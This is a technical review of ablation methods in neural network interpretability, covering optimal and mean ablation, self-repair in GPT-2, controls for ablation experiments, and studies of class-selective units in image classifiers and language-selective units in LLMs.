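A unit can be removed by fixing it at the constant a that does the least damage, measured as the average of L(M(x), M(x, a)) over inputs x. Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, a) is the output with the unit fixed at a, and L is a measure of the difference, such as KL divergence. The search for a starts from the unit's mean activation and adjusts it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage is at least that of the best constant in the mixture.

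If later layers respond linearly and L is squared error, the best constant is the mean. Otherwise the mean can be a poor choice. For example, a unit that only ever outputs 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, a value that later layers have never received from it.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the optimal ablation effect was 11% of the zero ablation effect, 33% of the mean ablation effect and 18% of the resample ablation effect. They therefore attribute most of what the older methods measure to spoofing. The smaller figures alone don't prove this, because optimal ablation gives the smallest effect by construction. A comparison with counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else, is better evidence. Optimal ablation's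 ranking of the components was the most similar to counterfactual ablation's (rank correlation 0.91), and zero ablation's was the least similar (0.59).

The constant chosen in optimal ablation might cause a computation that the intact model never uses for the task, as Li and Janson acknowledge. It can also overfit a small dataset. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, guards against overfitting by learning the constants on one part of the data and stopping when the loss on another part no longer improves.

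The choice of reference inputs also affects the result. Wang and colleagues calculated their mean activations from sentences with three unrelated names. If they had used the original sentences, the mean would still have given later heads the information that one name appears twice, which is much of what the model needs. The choice of replacement matters more when researchers ablate most of a network at once to isolate a circuit.

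Ablating a head also changes where later heads attend. To prevent this, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) recorded all the attention weights in an intact run and reused them in the ablated one. The results were similar to those of ordinary zero ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They work with pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a unit has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, replacing a with v gives a dose of

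λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2.

A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 substitutes the partner's signal. If the unit above is at 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, setting it to 5 gives a dose of 0 in both cases. Zero ablation, which sets the unit to 0, doesn't remove the signal here. It gives a dose of −5 on a true statement and +5 on a false one, so in both cases the later layers receive a "false" signal at five times the normal strength.

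### Redundant and jointly necessary units

Even with a perfect replacement value, the effects of removing components one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose two units, a and b, both have an activation of 1, and removing a unit sets its activation to 0. The table shows how much the output falls.

| Output | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
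| max(a, b) = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the output is the maximum of the two units, either unit can sustain it alone, so removing just one has no effect even though the output depends entirely on the pair. When the output is the minimum, it needs both units, so removing either one reduces it to zero. The two single effects then add up to 2, although the output was only 1, so they can't represent each unit's share of the output. The single effects add up to the joint effect only in the last row.

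Real networks show similar patterns. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did its task well when they removed any one MLP block except the first, but failed when they removed all the later blocks together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classified connections between components by these patterns and then removed one or two at a time. Removing one connection barely changed the KL divergence where either was enough, and removing the second added little to the damage from the first where both were necessary.

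Redundancy can also appear or disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied two heads in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that attend to words that clarify an ambiguous one. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage to the layer's representations than ablating either alone. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

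Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Automated searches save time but can miss redundant units. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads could produce the output, and none of the three search methods it tested found both.

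### Self-repair

In the maximum example, removing one unit doesn't change the other, whereas in self-repair, removing a component changes the output of later ones. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When the team ablated these heads, others that don't normally copy the name began to do so. The team called these replacements backup name movers.

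In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for, and resample ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn such backups from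 dropout, a training method that switches off random units. But the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They separated a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit, from the change that follows when later components react:

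self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found it in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

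Part of this repair comes from rescaling, without any backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its running vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division amplifies the contributions of the remaining components. Suppose the correct logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. If removing the head amplifies the remaining 9.5 by 2%, the logit falls to 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, which hides 38% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this scaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation tends to change the length most, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed.

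Removing a head can lower a logit by less than the head added to it, partly because later neurons were cancelling some of the head's contribution. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues now propose that most of it works like this opposing neuron. In four language models, they changed the dose on the one or two neurons that carried over half of the model's true-or-false judgement, and measured the contribution E of later units. Within the natural range, E was close to a straight line:

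E(λ) = own + γλ.

A unit with a negative slope γ opposes the main signal, but less strongly as the signal shrinks. Of 81 later units, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 reliably positive ones. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions don't describe the network as a whole. They also concede that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

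This account is compatible with a backup that appears to turn on only when another component is removed. A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model (a dose of 1) and 0.5 after an ablation (a dose of 0), but its contribution rises steadily as the dose falls, with no threshold. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the straight-line rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

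Dormant units are hard to find with single ablations. Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers intact and with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head with probability 0.94 using their method and 0.60 using single ablation, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The method still requires a researcher to know which main components to remove.

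### Activation times gradient

An attribution score estimates a unit's ablation effect from the gradient. Let f(a) be the output measure as a function of one unit's activation a, with everything else about the input fixed, and let f′(a) be the gradient. If f were a straight line, setting the unit to c would reduce the output by exactly

f(a) − f(c) = (a − c) · f′(a).

For zero ablation, c = 0 and the score is the activation times the gradient. One forward and one backward run give all the activations and gradients. A researcher can therefore score all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL on an input with a few times the computation of one ordinary run, instead of making a separate run for each neuron.

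The estimate fails where f bends between a and c. Here are four simple cases of zero ablation:

| Output f(a) | a | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, a − 5) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) | 6 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| max(a, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| min(a, 1) | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the output stops falling once a drops below 5, which can't be seen from the gradient at 6. The gradient would correctly estimate the effect of replacing the activation with a mean of 5, (6 − 5) × 1 = 1, because the function is linear between 5 and 6. The second function is almost flat at 6, so a small change barely affects the output, although a large one would halve it. The last two rows include another unit with an activation of 1. In one, that unit takes over when a falls, and in the other, it limits the output until a falls.

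Averaging the gradient at several points between a and c corrects much of the error from bends but takes more runs. RelP, another refinement, changes how the calculation passes backwards through nonlinear steps. Neither change reveals a perfectly dormant backup if the main components stay in place. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant unit, so no score based on these three quantities can distinguish the two. In their tests, the best gradient-based score from the intact model reached 0.67, compared with 0.94 for their own method on the same measure.

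Attribution scores are most useful for choosing a shortlist of units to ablate. Ablating them catches units with inflated scores, but units with wrongly low scores are never tested. Researchers could estimate how many units the shortlist missed by ablating a random sample of the rejected ones.

### Controls for an ablation experiment

Suppose a researcher removes 50 neurons that respond to mathematics and finds that the model gets worse at mathematics. This result has several less interesting explanations, and each needs its own control.

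| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| An equal number of random units | Removing any 50 neurons would do as much damage |
| Units matched for activity | The selected neurons are simply more active than most |
| Off-target tasks | The model has become worse at everything |
| Held-out data | The selection exploited accidents of one dataset |

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) compares the effect of each ablation with the average effect of ablating ten random sets of the same size. Ten sets are enough to show a large difference but are weak evidence for a small one. If the selected set were no different from a random set, it would still have a 1 in 11 chance of doing the most damage.

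Random units are often too easy a comparison. If the selected neurons have an average activation of 5 and the random ones 0.5, and their output vectors are equally long, zeroing a selected neuron moves the block's output ten times as far as zeroing a random one. A fairer comparison uses neurons from the same layers whose removal changes the block's output by a similar amount. Gong and colleagues used a stricter comparison to test their search for backups. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 and the backups were not exposed, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the original result.

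Off-target tasks separate specific from general damage, as the German and English texts did for the invented long-word neuron. They need a sensitive measure, because accuracy on an easy task may stay at 99% while the logit difference halves, which would make general damage look specific to mathematics. The comparison is also worth repeating with another replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its tests of necessity and specificity with mean ablation because zero has no special meaning in a model.

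Ablation effects, like selectivity, need to be measured on held-out data, because picking the 50 neurons with the largest measured effects exaggerates those effects. Learned replacement values also need to be tested on held-out data. In an experiment on factual recall, Li and Janson trained their constant replacement values on 60% of the prompts and reported results for the other 40%.

These controls help to interpret damage, but a removal that does no damage is harder to explain. The neurons might be irrelevant, or other components might have compensated. A researcher can distinguish the two by removing the neurons and the suspected backups together, then removing the backups alone. If removing the backups alone does little damage and the combined removal does a lot, the model needed at least one of the two groups.

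## Whether selective units matter in image classifiers

Much of the work on single units assumes that networks depend on the units with the clearest preferences. Researchers have tested this assumption in image classifiers since 2018. Their results depend on whether they measured overall accuracy or accuracy on particular classes, and on whether they removed units from a trained network or discouraged selectivity during training.

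### Selectivity and overall damage

In a 2018 study, Morcos and colleagues gave every unit a class selectivity score, which is high if the unit responds mainly to one class. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

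In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did almost no harm. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Depth alone could produce a negative correlation, because units in later layers were more selective and removing them did less damage. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found most of the negative relationship within the early layers and none in the later ones.

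Replacing removed channels with zero probably didn't inflate the damage. In tests that removed growing numbers of channels from the CIFAR-10 network, replacing each channel with its mean did more harm than replacing it with zero. These units output zero whenever their input sum is negative, so later layers often receive zeros.

The study's main question was why some networks generalise to new images and others don't. Networks that had to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that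 highly selective units might be harmful, and that focusing on them to understand a network could be misleading.

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a blog post about the study, Morcos and Barrett (2018) claimed more broadly that easily interpretable "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. The experiments had not tested this. A unit that detects fur is easy to interpret, but it may have a low class selectivity score because it responds to many classes of animal. The paper stated that it had not measured selectivity for features.

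### Damage to particular classes

Removing a single unit can severely reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset with 365 kinds of scene. One channel in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing that channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

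Each class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365 = 0.06 points. Removing another channel, which responded to waterfalls, cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. That loss alone would lower overall accuracy by 0.14 points.

For more than half of the channels in this layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, just as picking the most selective neuron exaggerates its selectivity. Suppose removing a channel randomly changed the result for 5% of the 200 test images that Places has per class, equally often for better and for worse. The largest of the 365 measured drops would then be about 5 points by chance. Chance could therefore contribute to a drop of 10 points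 but not explain one of 23 or 50. The pattern of damage also made sense, since removing the waterfall channel hurt recognition of fountains and hot springs too.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control with the same selection bias. They rotated the layer's activations into random mixtures, as in the rotation experiment of *Network Dissection*, and removed one mixture at a time. Removing a mixture generally did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing a channel did, so searching through many classes does not fully explain the class-specific damage.

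The two 2018 studies agree where they used the same measure. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, but it tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most. On units from two other copies, it was right 38% of the time using only class selectivity, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Recordings therefore contain a good deal of information about what removing a unit will do, although most of the predictions were wrong.

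Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed sets of units. They used VGG-16, a deeper classifier, which they also tested on the 365 scenes. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to distinguish that class from all others. They ranked the channels on training images and measured the effect of removing sets of them on held-out images, which avoids the selection bias. These are the results for ski resorts:

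| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The ski resort score gives equal weight to ski resorts and other scenes, so a network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50%. Removing the 20 channels lowered the score almost to that level, while keeping only those 20 preserved most of the network's accuracy. The 20 channels were therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts and, within this layer, nearly sufficient. The other classes gave similar results. Removing each class's top 20 channels left an average score of 53.0%, and removing the other 492 lowered the score by an average of 3.6 points.

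Removing only the top four channels for ski resorts lowered the score to 64.0%. These channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, so none was a ski resort detector. Bau and colleagues chose channels by their effect and then looked at what they responded to. This design can show whether important units tend to be interpretable, but it can't show that selective units are usually important. Channels that ranked in the top four for more classes matched labelled concepts better.

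### Three colourings of one map

*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) compared recording and ablation for every unit in three small networks. Each network had three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, two layers of 512 neurons, and ten outputs. M-Net classified handwritten digits with 99.0% test accuracy, K-Net classified cursive Japanese characters with 95.3%, and F-Net classified pictures of clothing with 91.2%.

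The team recorded the activations of 17,280 neurons in each network on 9,984 test images, giving a matrix of 172.5 million entries per network. They counted each position in a channel's map as a neuron. The total matches 64 maps of 14 × 14 positions, 64 of 7 × 7 and 64 of 3 × 3, plus the 1,024 neurons in the later layers. Nearly three quarters of the neurons (12,544) therefore belong to the 64 channels of the first layer.

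To find neurons that behave alike, Meyes and colleagues used UMAP, a method that draws a map in which items with similar values lie close together. Each point on the map is a neuron, and neighbouring points are neurons with similar activations across the test images. They coloured this map in three ways for a given class. The first colouring showed each neuron's activation on one example picture, and the second showed its class selectivity. The third showed the ablation-effect selectivity index,

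AES = (Δ_max − Δ_rest) / (Δ_max + Δ_rest),

where Δ_max is the largest change in accuracy that removing the unit causes in any class, and Δ_rest is the average change in the other classes. If removing a unit costs trousers 6 points and the other classes an average of 2, its AES is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

In the colourings of F-Net, the neurons most active on a picture of trousers formed different clusters from those most selective for trousers, and the ablation effects formed another pattern. More than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for pullovers, and almost three times as many had their most selective ablation effect on trousers as on pullovers. Removing any of the neurons with this effect on trousers lowered accuracy on trousers, whereas removing a few of the corresponding pullover neurons raised accuracy on pullovers. Classes that looked alike didn't necessarily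 have similar patterns.

Some of the disagreement may come from how Meyes and colleagues made the maps. The activation colouring uses a single picture, while class selectivity uses averages over many, so a neuron with an unusual response to that picture would look different on the two maps. Meyes and colleagues also compared the clusters by eye.

The ablation index has more serious problems. Like the class selectivity index it copies, it ignores the size of the damage. With about 1,000 test images per class, a unit whose removal causes one extra error in one class, and none elsewhere, scores 1, the same as a unit whose removal destroys the network's ability to recognise that class. The index is also unstable when changes in accuracy have opposite signs. If accuracy on trousers falls by 6 points and accuracy on the other classes rises by an average of 2, the index is (6 + 2) / (6 − 2) = 2.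 If the average rise is 5.9, the index is 119. Meyes and colleagues rescaled the scores by the largest positive and negative values, so one extreme score would make all the other units of that sign look almost neutral. The first layer's 12,544 points also have at most 64 different ablation scores, because removing a channel silences its whole map.

In another experiment they removed a random half of a layer's units, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the damage to each class. In M-Net, the damage was greatest for sevens and least for threes. They then looked for properties of a class that might explain such differences, including how often the intact network misclassified it and how separable it was. Separability is the share of an image's six nearest neighbours, on a map of the test images, that belong to the same class as the image. The table gives the correlations across classes, with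 p-values in brackets.

| Quantities compared | M-Net | K-Net | F-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error and damage from ablation | 0.26 (0.47) | 0.60 (0.07) | 0.48 (0.16) |
| Number of selective neurons and separability | 0.28 (0.44) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.61 (0.06) |
| Number of units with class-specific damage and separability | −0.31 (0.38) | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.68 (0.03) |

Each correlation is based on only ten classes, a limitation Meyes and colleagues acknowledge. The strongest, 0.68, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.92 and is the only one of the nine with a p-value below 0.05. If there were no true relationships and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one such result. The correlations therefore offer little evidence about why some classes are more fragile than others.

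Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither a unit's activation, nor its selectivity, nor the damage from removing it is enough on its own to establish its importance. The maps suggest that the three measures identify different units, but they don't show how much these sets of units overlap. Meyes and colleagues also pointed out that removing a unit can't show whether it is important by itself or is part of an important path through the network.

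### Penalising selectivity during training

Redundancy limits what all these ablations can show, because other units may carry the same information as the removed one. Leavitt and Morcos report in *Selectivity considered harmful* that Amjad and colleagues reproduced the 2018 result when they removed single units, but that removing units cumulatively suggested selectivity was beneficial.

Another limitation is that the rest of the network learned to work with the removed unit in place, so ablation can't show whether the network could have learned to do without it. Retraining is one way to find out. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) sets a network's largest weights to zero and retrains the others. Leavitt and Morcos instead controlled selectivity from the beginning of training by changing the quantity that training minimises to

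loss = classification loss − α × (mean class selectivity).

The mean is taken over the channels of each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, whose units each stand for one class and so have to be selective.

They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the penalty, mean selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Still stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts. The penalty did not improve the accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10, but it could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2% in accuracy.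 Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest strength tested, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy was only about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. The maximum they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations as well as in single units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed almost the same at every strength, which suggests that class information close to the output remained available in combinations of units.

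Raising a unit's activation equally for every class would also lower the index, without changing the differences between classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos also compared the networks with a similarity measure that ignores such shifts, and penalised networks still differed more from ordinary networks than from one another.

The training penalty shows that a network can learn to classify images well with much less class selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selectivity it has. Ablation showed that VGG-16 relied on a few channels to recognise ski resorts, even if another network could have learned the same task with less selective channels.

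The best level of selectivity also depends on the images a network has to handle. Meta AI (2020) reports that less selective networks coped better with blur and noise but were more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them.

### The first epochs of training

It is puzzling that ordinary training produces so much class selectivity if networks can do without much of it. To look for the reason, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity as ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity jumped throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell within about five epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

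They next removed channels from networks saved at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In two of the three groups of early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, and the pattern was less clear in the third. In all three groups, removing channels in random order did even more damage at every epoch. In the last group of layers, removing selective channels first did more damage throughout training than removing channels in random order.

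The stronger evidence comes from penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers at different times. With a penalty of α = −20 from the start of training, the network performed much worse than an ordinary one. When the same penalty began after one to five epochs, the network performed almost as well as an ordinary one. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that selectivity is necessary during a critical period at the beginning of training.

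Calling selective units "necessary" may be too strong. When the penalty was switched off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so the early suppression did no lasting harm. A milder penalty from the start (α = −1) made little difference, and the stronger penalty could also have disrupted early learning in ways unrelated to any need for selective units. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs hurt too, and both rewarding and penalizing it made the network predict a few classes too often.

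Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units begin as part of a shortcut, in which class-selective signals from early layers pass almost directly to the output. In the first epochs, early and late layers represented images in similar ways, which suggests that the network was still close to linear and could pass signals this way. If they are right, much of the selectivity in the early and middle layers of a trained network is left over from this shortcut. The similarity between layers fits this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

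### Class labels and shared features

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites the penalty experiments as evidence that selectivity is not necessary for better performance. This is a fair conclusion about class selectivity, but the experiments don't show that networks can do without units that detect particular features, because a good feature detector can have low class selectivity.

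Suppose a network has to recognise ski lodges, glaciers, city streets and beaches. It could do this perfectly with two units, one that detects snow and one that detects buildings. A second network could have one unit for each type of scene.

| Unit | Active for | Class selectivity | Accuracy after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow detector | Ski lodges and glaciers | 0.5 | 50% |
| Ski lodge detector | Ski lodges | 1.0 | At least 75% |

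Without the snow detector, the first network mistakes ski lodges for streets and glaciers for beaches. Without the ski lodge detector, the second network can fail on only one of four classes. Both units have a single clear meaning, but removing the less class-selective one does more damage. A negative correlation between class selectivity and overall damage could therefore arise even if every unit were a perfect detector. It would be most likely in early layers, which tend to detect simple patterns, such as textures, that many classes share. Morcos and colleagues found most of their negative correlation in these layers.

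Several results support this explanation. In VGG-16, the channels that mattered to the most classes also best matched labelled concepts. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity predicted how much removing it would damage its worst-hit class better than its match with a concept did. They attributed this to concept detectors contributing to many classes. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a study by Ukita of a much simpler feature, the orientation of edges, in which removing highly selective units hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

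The objection is weaker for datasets with many classes. Suppose a unit is equally active for m of K classes and silent for the rest. With r = (m − 1) / (K − 1), its class selectivity is

(1 − r) / (1 + r).

A detector for a feature found in five classes scores 0.38 if there are ten classes, but 0.98 if there are 365. A snow detector in a scene classifier could therefore look highly class-selective. Shared features could easily have affected the CIFAR-10 results. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, only features common to a large share of the classes would score low.

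Shared features might also explain why a moderate penalty helped ResNet18. The penalty could have favoured units like the snow detector over units like the ski lodge detector, which would lower class selectivity without making the units harder to interpret. But shared features can't explain the networks with the lowest selectivity. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 left a mean selectivity of about 0.01, whereas even a detector for a feature present in nine of the ten classes would score 0.06. Most units in that network must have had almost the same average activation for every class, yet its accuracy fell by only about 2%. These units could have detected features unrelated to class, such as an object's position, but they can't have cleanly detected features that distinguish the classes.

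These experiments also used fairly small networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters, and larger language models. They looked for neurons with closely matching activations in independently trained models. The number of such neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matching ones, so their share falls by 60%. These neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. An average over all units, like the one in the training penalty, could therefore miss changes in this small group. Finding the same neuron in two models suggests that it detects something useful, but researchers would need to remove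 it to find out whether either model relies on it.

Class-specific damage also occurs outside image classifiers. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed 26 neurons from an audio model that were selective for both classical music and jazz. This changed the model's accuracy on particular genres, while removing random neurons did not.

Selectivity for a feature doesn't guarantee importance either. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that reconstructs radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that changes pixel values even when the scene stays the same. The model had 36 neurons that remained selective for speckle when parts of the image were hidden. To test whether these neurons explained the damage done by speckle, they ran the model on a noisy image but replaced the neurons' activations with those from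 a clean version. This made the reconstruction slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 other neurons, chosen by an attribution score, recovered 44.1% of the lost accuracy on new scenes (measured as the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene). When the speckle-selective neurons kept their noisy values, 96.5% of this gain remained.

The 64 neurons carried information about the scene. Giving them clean activations from a different scene made the reconstruction worse, even when the change was equally large. Speckle contains no information about the scene, so a neuron selective for it may contribute little to the reconstruction, whereas a neuron selective for snow provides evidence that a scene classifier can use.

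A more direct test in image classifiers would apply Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to labelled features, such as snow or wheels, instead of classes. If networks trained this way classified images as accurately as ordinary networks, and the features could not be recovered from combinations of units either, that would be much stronger evidence that image classifiers don't need feature detectors.

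## Ablating function-selective neurons in language models

An image classifier has one task, and researchers can use its class labels to decide which preferences to look for in its units. A language model uses the same weights to do arithmetic, correct grammar and answer questions about stories. To find out whether it uses different units for these abilities, researchers have borrowed a two-step design from brain imaging.

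### Localizer contrasts

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by scanning the brain while the person reads sentences and again while the person reads lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences are candidate language areas. This comparison is called a localizer contrast, and the made-up words are its matched controls. Since they are also made of letters, subtracting the response to them removes the response to letters. A researcher studying a language model uses the same kind of contrast to select units, then removes those units and compares the damage to the target task with the damage to other tasks.

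AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took their inputs from the brain experiments. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and ranked every unit by

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations on the two kinds of input, s₁ and s₂ its standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of inputs. The top 1% became the model's "language network". Since a ranking always has a top 1%, only the ablation can provide evidence that a language network exists.

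The units were the coordinates of the model's running vector, recorded after each block, rather than MLP neurons. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 units in total. Each coordinate contains the sum of what all the earlier blocks have added to it, so removing one can disturb many computations at once.

### Double dissociations

Suppose a researcher selects one set of neurons with a grammar contrast and another with an arithmetic contrast, and removes each set in turn. These are invented drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

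| Neurons removed | Drop on grammar test | Drop on arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-selective | 30 | 2 |
| Arithmetic-selective | 3 | 25 |

The top row alone is a single dissociation, which could arise simply because the grammar test is more sensitive to any damage to the model. The bottom row rules this out, because there performance drops more on the arithmetic test. The two rows together are a double dissociation.

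Researchers sometimes test for this pattern with a single number, the interaction. For each set of neurons, they subtract the damage to the other task from the damage to the set's own task, then add the two differences. Here the interaction is (30 − 2) + (25 − 3) = 50. A positive interaction is weaker evidence than a double dissociation. If the bottom row were 20 and 15, the interaction would still be 28 − 5 = 23, although removing the "arithmetic" neurons would harm grammar more than arithmetic.

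### The LLM language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured language selectivity in 18 models and ablated language units in ten of them, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They removed the 0.125% to 1% of units most selective for language and tested the models on three collections of language tasks. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen units, using three different sets for each model. Averaging the published scores over the ten models and three collections gives 73.3% for the intact models, 44.8% after removing the most language-selective 1% of units, and 70.9% after removing a random 1%.

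The difference was also obvious in what the models wrote. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", all the intact models shown in the paper produced "jumps over the lazy dog". Four of the five still wrote exactly that after losing 1% of their units at random, but all five wrote gibberish after losing their language units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the selected units on new inputs. The units responded most to sentences and less to scrambled sentences or grammatical nonsense, as the brain's language areas do. They responded more to ordinary language than to equations and computer code, so their selectivity wasn't an artifact of the 480 original inputs.

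This is good evidence that the models depend on these units more than on random ones, but it doesn't show that the units are specific to language. That would require also testing a task that the models can still do without them. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that this separation is "not evident in LLMs", since a model without its language units can't process the question and so fails at any task given in words.

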